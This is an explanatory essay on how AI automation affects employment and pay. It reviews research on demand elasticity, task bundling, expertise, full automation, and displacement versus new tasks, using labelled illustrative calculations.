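Richmond then sorts the jobs into four groups.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Typical combination |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18 percent | High exposure, little need for a person, demand too weak to make up for the time saved |
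| Likely to reorganize | 24 percent | High exposure, a person still necessary, demand too weak to make up for the time saved |
| Could grow with AI | 12 percent | High exposure, demand that responds strongly |
| Less immediate change | 46 percent | No clear pressure in one direction |

The second group shows that employment can fall even in jobs where the law or the customer insists on a human, though many people believe these jobs are safe. Richmond gives the example of lawyers, who may remain necessary because someone has to represent the client. If each lawyer can handle far more work and lower fees don't attract many more clients, there will still be fewer lawyers. Richmond uses the groups to show where pressure may appear first, not to forecast job losses.

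The elasticities are the weakest part, because they are a language model's guesses based on job descriptions. Richmond gave a version of GPT-5.4 a profile of each occupation's tasks and asked it to estimate how much more of the occupation's output people, firms and governments would want over the next two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent and the quality stayed the same. The model rated software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic occupations and firefighters among the least.

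The instructions supplied much of the reasoning behind these sensible-sounding answers. The model was told to choose values near zero where emergencies, public budgets, legal mandates or insurance limit demand, and larger values where a lower price would bring in new buyers. The estimates may so mostly reflect what an economist would guess. Richmond acknowledges that elasticity is the least directly observed part of the framework and that the estimates are no substitute for causal evidence.

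Few measured elasticities are available for comparison. Richmond cites one of 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin and considers it largely consistent with the model's estimates of 0.3 to 0.45. However, it is 1.6 to 2.4 times as high, and it seems to describe demand for teachers rather than for teaching. The difference hardly matters for teachers, because all of these values are well below 1. An error of that size would matter for an occupation that the model puts at 0.8, because the true elasticity could be above 1.

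Richmond's method is inspired by *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), which uses GPT to measure qualities of texts, such as how strongly a speech favours innovation. Asirvatham and colleagues compared GPT's labels with human ones on more than 1,000 tasks and found them generally indistinguishable. This is good evidence that GPT can classify and rate text about as well as people can, but poor evidence that it can estimate elasticities, because a careful human reader couldn't find the elasticity of demand for graphic design in a description of what graphic designers do.

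Even perfect elasticity estimates would have to be combined with the job's cost share. The scale on Richmond's chart of elasticities ends at 1.8. At that value, with 90 percent of the job automated, the employment formula gives a headcount of 6.3 times the old level if labour is the whole cost, but only 0.29 times if labour is half. Richmond's own employment calculation assumes only a 10 percent rise in productivity at the affected tasks, so a job in the growing group could still shrink if AI took over most of it.

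Richmond also compares the groups with actual ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025. Use covered 23.8 percent of working time in the jobs at higher risk, 22.7 percent in the jobs that could grow, and 6.4 percent in those with less immediate change. Usage data can therefore confirm that AI is more useful in some occupations than in others, but they can't test the elasticities, which separate many of the growing jobs from the shrinking ones.

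Unemployment didn't rise more in the high-risk jobs than in the others either. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points among people in the high-risk jobs, and by the same amount in both the jobs likely to reorganize and the jobs that could grow. It rose most, by 0.6 points, in the jobs where Richmond expects the least immediate change.

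## Whether the job stays together and who can do what remains

The headcount formula gives the hours of human work that remain, but those hours may no longer make up one job, and other people may be able to do them. Suppose software takes over half the working time of both the handlers and the mailroom clerks at the invented claims office. The handlers still phone claimants and decide disputed claims. The person who talked to the claimant usually makes the better decision, so the office keeps both tasks with the same person and gives each handler more cases. The clerks still open parcels and deliver paper files. A receptionist can do both tasks between visitors, so the office may stop employing mailroom clerks altogether, even though half of their work still needs a person.

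A bundle is a set of tasks that a firm keeps in one job because separating them would be costly. The handlers' remaining tasks form a much stronger bundle than the clerks'.

### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. AI can assist a person who keeps both tasks, or it can do its task alone while a person does only the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one over and the job narrows. In a strong bundle, the firm can't reassign one task without the other, so AI improves the work but the person still does the whole job.

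Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, a post from Luis Garicano's newsletter, gives three reasons why separating tasks can be costly:

- **Coordination:** Work may have to pass back and forth between AI and people many times. One senior manager rejected such a split because "The coordination cost would be too high."
- **Shared context:** A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the medical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.
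- **Liability:** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, it is hard to tell whose fault it was. Banks, regulators and clients want someone they can hold responsible.

The claims office illustrates the effect on employment. Each case costs $2,000, half of it for 20 hours of a handler's time. Software now prepares the case file, which used to take 10 of those hours, so the automated share is 0.5. If handlers can phone claimants without studying the file, the bundle is weak and human time per case falls to 0.5 of its original level. If they need to know the file in detail, they might spend 8 hours reviewing what the software wrote, and human time falls only to 0.9. The table assumes free software, fixed wages and prices that fall as much as costs.

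| Illustration: handlers employed, out of 100 before | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bundle (h = 0.5) | 67 | 89 | 119 |
| Strong bundle (h = 0.9) | 95 | 100 | 105 |

With the weak bundle, the office loses jobs if the elasticity is below the break-even value of about 2.4. This is why Garicano and colleagues conclude that weak bundles lose jobs only when demand is sufficiently inelastic. With the strong bundle, the software saves so little time that the office avoids most of the job losses at low elasticities but also misses most of the gains at high ones.

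A strong bundle keeps the job whole but doesn't guarantee that as many people will have it. If AI also halved the time handlers spend on phone calls and decisions, an office with a strong bundle could lose just as many handlers.

The tasks bundled into a job can also become easier to separate. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Garicano argued that the real threat to workers is this unbundling rather than automation. If coordination becomes easier, AI can take over more tasks and leave people with little of the original job. Many more people can do what is left, so pay falls.

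Demirer and colleagues describe one way AI itself could start this process. Firms bundle tasks partly to avoid handovers, during which a worker may have to wait. A half-hour wait costs $30 if the worker earns $60 an hour. If AI does the difficult part and the firm needs only a $20-an-hour worker to check its work, the same wait costs $10, so the firm has less reason to keep the tasks together.

Nobody knows yet which bundles will last, and Garicano acknowledged the lack of good research on this. His example of a strong bundle is radiology. The field is still hiring at record levels, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that radiologists would lose their jobs. But a job can also stay whole because AI isn't yet good enough to do any of its tasks alone. In that case, better AI could break up the job even if coordination stays as difficult as it is now.

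### How firms redraw jobs

A firm that automates part of a job can also move the remaining tasks to different people. Gans (2026) models this choice in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* and illustrates it with a radiologist in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Before AI, the radiologist reads images and advises other doctors, while a technical specialist handles quality assurance. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could create one job that combines advising doctors with supervising the AI model, or it could split the work between a senior clinician who advises and a specialist who supervises. A skill such as spotting when a model has become unreliable hardly affected the radiologist's old salary but could greatly affect the new one.

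In Gans's revised version of the paper, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. A firm that adds easy tasks to an expert's job therefore pays an expert's wage for easy work. If the firm gives those tasks to someone else, that person has to work out what the expert already knew about the case.

Suppose an expert earns $150 an hour and an assistant $40, and a task takes either of them an hour once they know the case. If the assistant needs half an hour to learn the case, having the assistant do the task costs $60 instead of $150, and the firm should split the job. If learning the case takes the assistant three hours, the cost rises to $160, and the expert should keep the task.

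A machine with a standard interface tends to split jobs, because people can pass work to and from it without knowing much about each other's part. A machine that works well only for someone who knows the case can make a job broader. AI can also lead firms to divide work between jobs differently without automating anything, for instance by summarizing a case so well that a colleague can take over in minutes.

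A strong bundle may protect only the most expert person involved. A senior lawyer who used to give document review to a junior colleague might do it with AI instead. The senior lawyer's job survives with one more task, while the junior job disappears, along with a way of learning the profession.

This creates a problem for studies of AI and pay. Researchers often compare wages in more and less exposed occupations while assuming that each job still consists of the tasks it had before AI. Suppose AI lowers pay by 5 percent in exposed jobs when firms keep the remaining tasks together. But firms split most exposed jobs among specialists, who do only what they are best at, and this raises average pay in exposed jobs by 8 percent. The researchers would find that pay in exposed occupations rose by about 3 percent. Anyone who used that result to predict pay in a job that firms don't split would expect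 it to rise, when it would actually fall.

If firms instead merge the remaining tasks into broad jobs, the error can go in the opposite direction. Gans shows that the direction of the error can't be known from exposure alone, so researchers have to observe how firms redrew the jobs. Official occupation categories make this harder because a worker's title may stay the same when the job has changed completely, or change when the work is nearly the same.

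### Whether the remaining work is harder or easier

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, take the bundle of tasks in each job as given and ask who can do the tasks that remain. They assume that people can do any task at or below their level of expertise but none above it. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), a report on a talk by David Autor, illustrates this with an air traffic controller, who could do a crossing guard's job, although the guard couldn't do the controller's. Everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task limits who can enter.

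When automation removes a job's easier tasks, fewer people can do the work that remains, so pay tends to rise and employment tends to fall. Removing the expert tasks tends to have the opposite effect.

An example with two invented occupations shows how this works. Tax advisers and stock clerks each number 1,000, earn $24 an hour and spend half their time on easy tasks and half on hard ones. Labour is the whole cost of what they produce. Free software then takes over half of each job:

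- **Tax advisers** lose the form-filling and keep the difficult cases. Only 800 of them can do difficult cases all day, and training more would take years. They won't work for less than $24.
- **Stock clerks** lose the record-keeping and price calculations and keep the counting and shelving. Plenty of people can do that and will accept $20.

| Illustration | Tax advisers | Stock clerks |
|---|---|---|
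| Before automation | 1,000 people at $24 | 1,000 people at $24 |
| After, elasticity of 0.5 | 707 people at $24 | 775 people at $20 |
| After, elasticity of 1 | 800 people at $30 | 1,200 people at $20 |
| After, elasticity of 2 | 800 people at $38 | 2,880 people at $20 |

With an elasticity of 1, halving the labour needed per unit of work would leave employment in both occupations unchanged if pay stayed the same. But employers can't find 1,000 qualified tax advisers, so they bid up the pay of the 800 who are qualified. Stock clerks' pay falls, which lowers the price of their work further and creates 200 more jobs.

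Demand matters as much as expertise. With an elasticity of 0.5, employers want only 707 tax advisers, so the 800 who qualify are no longer scarce and get no raise. Stock clerks lose both pay and jobs. With an elasticity of 2, clients want much more tax advice, but too few people are qualified to give it, so pay rises instead of the number of jobs.

Unlike this example, Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand is always elastic and that everyone in an occupation can already do its hardest task. In the model, removing easy tasks therefore leaves an occupation's employment unchanged, and employment falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter.

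### Forty years of changing tasks

To test these predictions, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks that US government catalogues listed for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. The wording had changed, so they used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings, then classified each task as removed, retained or added.

Autor and Thompson then scored the expertise each task needs from the words in its description. Expert words tend to be rare and to occur mostly in one field. Anyone who reads "elasticity", for example, can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it could appear in a novel, a newspaper or a medical textbook. They took word frequencies from American school and college reading, in which "luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". They also used a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know, to reduce errors from words like "mop", which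 is uncommon in print but not technical.

The scores predict pay fairly well. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 36 percent more, and roughly half that gap remained among occupations with similar levels of education. But some individual scores are odd. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much, and executives score too low because their task descriptions are vague ("improve efficiency"). Looking at changes within each occupation should remove some of these errors.

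If an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew about 1.8 percent more than it otherwise would have, and its employment about 5 percent less. Apart from this effect, an occupation that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent higher employment. Automating an expert task can therefore reduce employment by leaving the occupation with less to do, and increase it by letting more people do the work that remains.

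Autor and Thompson's main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost many routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving tasks. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
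|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (down 32 percent) | $13.07 | $18.17 (up 39 percent) |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (up 175 percent) | $14.30 | $12.43 (down 13 percent) |

In 1980 the inventory clerks earned more than the accounting clerks, but by 2018 the accounting clerks earned 46 percent more. Average pay across all occupations rose by roughly a quarter in that time, so relative to other workers, the accounting clerks gained only about 10 percent and the inventory clerks lost about 30 percent.

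Expertise may not be the only reason for these changes. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks could have fallen because each clerk became more productive and businesses didn't want much more bookkeeping. Growth in warehousing could explain some of the new jobs for inventory clerks.

Taxi driving raises the same difficulty. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Neil Thompson explains that drivers used to need detailed knowledge of local streets, which GPS made unnecessary. According to Stanford HAI, the number of drivers rose by 249 percent between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated. But Uber also made taxis easier to order, which probably increased demand.

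A stricter test uses the fact that computers mostly took over routine tasks, which fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to a third in 2018. Autor and Thompson calculated how much each occupation's expertise score would change if it lost all its routine tasks, and checked whether the calculated change predicted later changes in pay and employment. It predicted pay well, but across 300 occupations it didn't predict employment. A clear effect on employment appeared only after they excluded four occupations that had shrunk dramatically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar machines.

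Autor and Thompson had already left out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers because all of these occupations' tasks counted as routine, which left nothing to score. They explain that the four shrinking occupations don't fit their assumption that some tasks always remain for people. That is a fair reason to exclude those occupations from a test of the model, but they are also the ones most like a job that is 90 percent automated. The evidence that easier entry creates jobs is therefore weakest for the jobs that machines change most. The data also end four years before ChatGPT, and Autor said in his talk that it is still unclear which tasks AI will remove.

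### Which workers gain

People in the same occupation can be good at different parts of it, so automation can help some and harm others. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) gives the example of two lawyers. When AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who specialized in it loses, while a colleague who is better with clients gains.

The next table shows this for an office job split evenly between processing records and dealing with customers. A worker's pay equals the average value of their time across the two tasks. Software then takes over the record processing.

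| Illustration: hourly figures | Value at records | Value with customers | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at records | $30 | $14 | $22 | $18, in another job |
| Good with customers | $14 | $30 | $22 | $30 |
| Very poor at records | $6 | $30 | $20, in another job | $30 |

The record specialist would earn only $14 by staying, so she leaves for a job that pays $18. The person who is very poor at records used to avoid the office because she would have earned only $18 there, but now she joins it. Average pay in the occupation rises from $22 to $30, although half of the original staff had to leave and take a pay cut.

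Freund and Mann estimated how common each of these outcomes would be if large language models automated the information-processing tasks most exposed to them. This requires knowing how good people are at each task, which surveys rarely measure. They inferred these skills from people's job choices and earnings, using a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. For someone who has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, for example, they could infer coding skill from the engineering salary and then writing skill from the economist's salary.

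They found the same three groups as in the table. People who had chosen office jobs because they were good at processing information left and lost the most. Those who were better at coordination or dealing with customers stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into these jobs once the jobs no longer required processing information. Average wages rose in the most exposed occupations, but largely because different people now worked in them.

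These results are projections that hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they leave out the changes in sales that determine how many jobs there are for the people who stay or join. They still show that a rising average wage in an exposed occupation is poor evidence that the people who worked there before are better off.

### The remainder effect

Automation can also make skill more valuable in the tasks that people still do. Bessen, Denk and Meng argue in *The Remainder Effect* (2022) that when machines make the rest of production more efficient, a mistake in the remaining tasks wastes more output. Employers then have a reason to hire more skilled people or pay more for good work. The focus effect, by contrast, comes from workers having more time for each remaining task.

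Bessen and colleagues use nineteenth-century weavers as their historical example. As looms became more automatic, each weaver looked after more of them, and fast, attentive work on the remaining tasks, such as fixing broken threads, became more valuable. New weavers quadrupled their hourly output in about a year, and weavers' real pay rose substantially over the century. Bessen and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the 98 percent fall in weaving time per yard to better workers. By that estimate, machines were responsible for less of the fall than Bessen's other accounts suggest.

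To look for the effect in modern firms, Bessen and colleagues used US online job advertisements from January 2014 to June 2019. They identified firms that suddenly hired many more software developers, which usually meant they were building their own systems. In 81 percent of these cases, the firm also asked for skills related to automation, such as using software that manages customer records. They then compared these firms with others that began similar projects later.

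After the investment, firms asked for more skills in jobs outside information technology, even those that don't require a degree. The increases ranged from 3 to 13 percent depending on the type of skill. Firms also offered higher pay for jobs with similar education and experience requirements. The pay increase was largest, at 9.1 percent, for nonroutine cognitive jobs, which involve tasks such as analysis and management. Firms that suddenly hired more engineers and technicians instead of software developers showed no similar effects.

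Only about 1 percent of firms invested in software this abruptly, so the results may not apply to a typical employer. Advertised pay is also what a firm offers new hires, who may be more skilled than its current workers. Pay offers rose for routine manual jobs too, but the same firms advertised fewer of those jobs.

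## When the last human tasks are automated

Nineteenth-century weavers became more valuable as looms improved because each loom still needed someone to fix broken threads. Workers gain from partial automation only while some task like this remains. Once machines can do every task, workers have no remaining tasks to focus on, and extra customers create no work for people.

Employment can fall abruptly when the last human tasks are automated. Suppose labour is a product's whole cost, machines are free and the price elasticity of demand is 2. Employment is then 1/h times its old level, where h is the share of the work still done by people: 10 times at 90 percent automation, 50 times at 98 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. At 100 percent it falls to zero, although the trend up to 99 percent would have predicted further growth. Few real jobs would grow for that long, because other costs limit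 how far the price can fall.

### How the value of human work can reverse

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models this reversal. In the model, a task consists of two complementary sub-tasks, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of the other. Growiec compares partial automation, in which machines can replace people only in the first sub-task, with full automation, in which they can replace people in both.

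In a simplified example, an office has 100 people, and each case takes one hour to prepare the file and one hour to decide the claim. Machine capacity is the number of hours of human work that machines can do in an hour.

| Illustration | Machine capacity | Cases per hour | Cases added by one more person | Share of output due to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
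| Machines prepare files | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 63% |
| Machines prepare files | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Machines do both | 200 | 150 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Machines do both | 1,000 | 550 | 0.5 | 9% |

Without machines, one more person adds half a claim per hour to output, because each claim takes two hours of work. Once machines can prepare more files than the office needs, everybody decides claims, and one more person adds a whole claim per hour. Pay doubles if it follows what an extra worker adds. More machines would not raise output further, because people can decide only 100 claims an hour.

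When machines can also decide claims, this bottleneck disappears. Output jumps, but one more person again adds only half a case, so pay falls back to its old level. As the office adds machines, people's share of output shrinks towards zero.

Growiec's full model gives similar results. Under partial automation, wages rise to an upper limit and labour's share of output approaches 100 percent. Under full automation, that share approaches zero, but wages don't collapse. They level off if machines are perfect substitutes for people within each sub-task, and otherwise grow more slowly than output. Pay halves in the example because machines are already plentiful when they become able to decide claims.

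Growiec also finds that people work more under partial automation and less under full automation, and he calls the fall in work under full automation technological unemployment. In this part of the model, however, one household represents everybody and consumes all the output, including what the machines produce, so it works less because it is wealthy enough to. A claims handler who owns no machines would have no income from them to replace lost wages.

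The model assumes that everyone can do every sub-task. Growiec acknowledges that if some people can't do the remaining one, unemployment can also arise under partial automation. He also leaves out new tasks, which could keep people employed until machines can do those too.

Growiec's historical examples are less convincing than the model. He compares Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which began with a team of fifteen and sold for over $1 billion two years later. But Instagram didn't take over making cameras and film, and many people work in the factories that make phones. He also describes Amazon as delivering books without human input, although its warehouses employ huge numbers of people.

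### Amodei's "usual hump"

Amodei described a similar sequence in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, a Bloomberg Originals film released on 10 June 2026. He told the interviewer, Emily Chang, that AI is making people more productive, but "that's the usual hump." He again gave the example of a tenfold gain at 90 percent automation, but said that "eventually, it gets close to 100%", and that someone then has to find people something else to do.

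He gave more detail in a longer cut that Bloomberg released a week later, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said AI writes almost all the code at Anthropic and still makes its software engineers more productive. But the company is starting to see that AI may not make some people more productive, because it is better to let the AI work alone. Demand is growing for engineers who also talk to customers, though Amodei said not every software engineer fits that role. He expected entry-level jobs in banking and finance to go through the same two stages, and said he was uncertain about the long run.

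Amodei seems to have already regarded the tenfold gain as a temporary stage when he praised it in New York on 5 May. A photo caption in Lichtenberg's July article dates the Bloomberg interview to 30 April, five days earlier.

He gave no figures for how many of Anthropic's engineers have reached the second stage, and few workers elsewhere seem to have reached it. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says in CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on AI job displacement* that replacing workers was a tiny fraction of what AI did in 2025 and 2026. This replacement occurred mostly in customer support and in jobs outside the United States.

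### The incentive to automate the last task

Even if machines could do the last human task in a job, a firm would still have to pay to automate it. Imas argues that firms have the strongest reason to pay for this task. Suppose each task costs $10 million to automate. If a firm automates one of 20 human tasks, it still has to keep its workers for the other 19, but automating the last one lets it do without them.

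How much a firm saves by automating the last task depends on whether it cut staff as it automated the earlier ones. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who earn the same salary and divide their time equally among 20 tasks. If the firm cuts staff in step with automation, automating each task saves five salaries, including the last task, when only five workers remain. If the firm keeps all 100 workers and moves them to the remaining tasks, automating the last one saves 100 salaries.

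| Illustration: before the last task is automated | Yearly saving from automating it | Time to recover $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 workers left | $0.4 million | 25 years |
| 40 workers left | $3.2 million | About 3 years |
| 100 workers left | $8 million | 15 months |
| 100 workers left, with pay up 50 percent | $12 million | 10 months |

A firm's incentive to automate the last task is therefore the total pay of the people who still do it, and Imas's argument holds only where partial automation hasn't already removed most of them. A firm might have kept them because sales grew twentyfold, or to give each customer twenty times as much attention on the last task. In the second case, a machine that only matches the old quality would make the product worse, so the firm would have less reason to buy it.

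Some firms can't cut staff in proportion to the tasks they automate because each job still needs a whole person. A truck needs one driver whether software steers for none of the journey or for 95 percent of it. A company with 100 trucks saves no salaries until it can run them without drivers, and then it saves all 100. Imas's argument is strongest for jobs like this.

The more partial automation raises employment and pay, the more an employer can save by replacing the workers.

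The last task may cost far more to automate than the others, since firms usually start with the cheap ones. Li and colleagues argue that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. If automating the last task cost $100 million, even the firm with 100 workers would need more than 12 years to recover it. But a software company that sells to every firm in the industry can spread the cost across them. Imas puts the number of American truck drivers at roughly 3 million. Assuming they earn $50,000 each, their wages total $150 billion a year, which would justify a very large investment.

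### Why jobs with few tasks are at greater risk

In Edhan and Hellman's model (*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, 2026), a job keeps its human worker as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person, so jobs with few tasks are easier to automate completely. The next table assumes that the tasks machines can do are scattered at random across jobs.

| Illustration: share of all tasks machines can do | Two-task jobs fully automatable | Eight-task jobs | Twenty-task jobs |
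|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 64% | 17% | 1% |
| 90 percent | 81% | 43% | 12% |
| 99 percent | 98% | 92% | 82% |

Having many tasks protects a job well from full automation until machines can do nearly everything, and then the protection disappears quickly. But tasks within a job tend to resemble each other, so an AI model that can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks can probably do the last one too. More of the jobs with many tasks would then become fully automatable early on.

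Imas concludes that people should worry more about trucking and warehousing than exposure scores suggest. A long-haul driver's main task is to move the truck safely from one place to another, while other people handle the loading and logistics. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run self-driving trucks on limited routes. A management consultant has at least seven or eight distinct tasks, so AI can help with many of them while the firm still needs the consultant. Scores of exposure to language models are higher for the consultant, partly because they don't measure progress in self-driving.

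But the number of tasks depends on who writes the list. Drivers also inspect the truck, secure the load and deal with breakdowns. A haulage company could give much of this work to depot staff, and the driver's job would disappear even though people still did several of its tasks. The consultant's tasks are harder to hand to someone else because they all depend on knowing the client. So the number of remaining tasks that the same person must do is a better measure of risk than the total number remaining.

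### What can keep a task human

A firm may keep people on a task that a machine can do, and some reasons for doing so are likely to last much longer than others.

**The cost of rare errors** could change fastest. Suppose the claims office spends $100 per case on two hours of staff time, which prevents some wrong decisions that would each cost $50,000 in court. The staff time saves money if it prevents more than one such error in every 500 cases. If an error cost $10 million, the threshold would be one in 100,000. A better AI model could leave staff with too few errors to prevent to meet either threshold as soon as the office installs it. Once the model makes fewer serious errors than a person does, letting people overrule it may cause more errors than it prevents.

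Proving that the system has crossed the threshold can take much longer. As a rule of thumb, 1,500 cases without a serious error show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 500. An office with 10,000 cases a year would need about eight weeks to handle that many. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 such cases, or 30 years at one office. If 1,000 offices of that size used the same system and pooled their records, they would need 11 days.

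Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last for many tasks because accuracy is costly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model where machines improve without limit as data accumulates. Under its assumptions, the economy eventually becomes fully automated, even if the tasks are complements and some start with far less data than others. Li and colleagues instead look for the cheapest degree of automation at given costs. Both could be right, because full automation could take a very long time.

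**Liability** could change within a few years. Clients want someone to hold responsible, but this doesn't have to be the person who did the work. An AI supplier or insurer could agree to pay for mistakes, and probably would once it had enough records to estimate their cost. Courts may take longer to settle disputes over who is at fault.

**Law** is harder to predict. A legislature can abolish a licensing rule with one vote, but members of the profession have good reason to oppose the change, and states or countries may decide differently. Even a lasting requirement may save few jobs. If the law only requires a person to sign each decision, and signing takes three minutes, 10,000 cases a year take 500 hours, a quarter of one full-time job.

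**Buyers' preference** for a human depends partly on what it costs them. At the claims office with 90 percent automation, a case costs $1,100, including $100 for staff. A client who values talking to a person at more than $100 will keep paying for it, but might not pay $1,000 extra for a service provided almost entirely by people. Preferences can also change as people get used to machines, or as customers arrive who never knew the human version.

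Both Amodeis expect this preference to last in at least some jobs. In the Bloomberg film, Daniela Amodei predicts that AI will soon be good at suggesting diagnoses and tests, while doctors concentrate on physical examinations and on how patients are coping. Doctors could then keep their jobs but earn less, because many more people can comfort a patient than can diagnose one. Dario Amodei also expects people to keep some role in directing AI in line with human values, but he doesn't know how "thin versus thick" that role will be.

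The need for **physical presence** will probably change most slowly. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, Anthropic's estimate implies that robots will take decades to compete with people on even a tenth of job tasks. AI that speeds up robotics research could shorten this considerably. Driving is already an exception because the truck exists and only the driver has to be replaced.

### Signs that a job is close to full automation

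A few observations would suggest that people's remaining tasks are about to go:

- Machines complete a growing share of cases without anyone's help.
- People spend most of their remaining time checking the machine's work and rarely change anything.
- Results are no worse in a random sample of cases that nobody checked.
- Experts no longer get better results from AI than beginners do.
- Suppliers charge for each finished case instead of each user, and accept liability for errors.
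- Regulators and insurers allow the machine to operate with nobody present.

The random sample matters because people may also stop correcting a machine when they stop paying attention. Expertise still helps. Lichtenberg reports McCrory's finding that people who know more about a field succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes.

Pay and hiring can keep rising until just before a job is fully automated, so their rise is not evidence that the job is safe. In the example based on Growiec's model, pay was highest immediately before machines could decide claims. In the example with an elasticity of 2, employment doubled as automation rose from 98 to 99 percent.

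Pay and hiring can also rise for years because machines can't do the remaining task, so these increases are not evidence that a job is about to disappear. Average pay is an ambiguous signal for the whole economy as well. Edhan and Hellman find that near full automation, total labour income can fall because fewer jobs need people, while average income in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises.

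Full automation may also arrive less suddenly than these examples suggest, because machines can take over one type of case at a time. Suppose staff spend 20 hours on every claim until software starts settling the simplest 60 percent alone. More than half of the cases are then fully automated, even though no one's whole job is. If staff still spend 20 hours on each remaining claim, average human time per claim falls to 8 hours, or 0.4 of its old level. The average would be the same if software did most of the work on every claim and staff spent 8 hours on each. Distinguishing the two situations would require separate records for each type of claim.

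## From one occupation to the whole economy

When an occupation shrinks, the people who leave it usually look for other work, and its customers have money left over to spend on something else. Suppose software takes over 90 percent of the work at the invented claims office. The office still handles 10,000 cases a year and passes the whole saving on to its clients. Ninety people lose their jobs, and the clients save the $9 million a year those people used to earn. If the clients spend this money elsewhere and 60 percent of it ends up as wages, it pays for 54 jobs at the old salary. The other $3.6 million goes to the owners of companies and property, who also spend or invest it. The fall in the office's headcount therefore doesn't show how many of the 90 are still out of work a year later.

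Job growth at a firm that automates is an equally poor guide to total employment. Restrepo notes that such firms tend to gain sales and staff relative to their competitors, whether total employment rises or falls.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Technology can also create new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and weigh it against the displacement and productivity effects. While machines took over American farm work, factories and offices created jobs for machinists, engineers and clerks. Computers replaced people at some office tasks but also created work in app development, database design and computer security. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

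Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the three effects by looking at total wages, which equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. Displacement lowers labour's share, new tasks raise it, and higher productivity raises output.

According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, total US wages per person grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1947 to 1987, and new tasks fully made up for displacement by automation. Growth then slowed to about 1.3 percent a year and had almost stopped by the last two decades of the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slowdown to weaker productivity growth, fewer new tasks and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing.

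Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* gives figures from a related study by Acemoglu and Restrepo. In industries that adopted automation, displacement amounted to 17 percent of jobs between 1947 and 1987, and new opportunities to 19 percent. Between 1987 and 2016, the figures were 16 and 10 percent. The second period is 11 years shorter, so displacement per year rose from about 0.43 to 0.55 percent, while new opportunities fell from about 0.48 to 0.34 percent.

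These effects are hard to observe directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from changes in each industry's labour share that changes in wages and machine costs can't explain. Anything else that lowers the share, such as firms gaining more power to raise prices, could therefore look like displacement. Their estimates are related to separate measures of automation and new tasks, which makes this less of a worry.

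### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo expect so-so machines, which displace many people but save little money, to appear mainly where wages were low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces.

Suppose labour earns 60 percent of national income, and machines take over a tenth of what people do, which lowers labour's share to 54 percent. Output then has to grow by 11 percent for total wages to stay the same. Machines that are 5 percent cheaper than the workers save only 0.3 percent of the economy's total costs, while machines that are 80 percent cheaper save 4.8 percent. The rest of the growth has to come from other sources, such as more investment or new tasks, and much more of it is needed when the machines are only slightly cheaper. Automating the same tasks is therefore more likely to reduce total wages when the machines save little than when they save a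 lot.

So-so automation could also help explain why US productivity growth slowed after 1987 although displacement sped up.

### Why a tenfold gain in one job adds little to national output

A useful first estimate of the gain to the whole economy is:

**saving in total cost = the affected work's share of total cost × the saving on that work**

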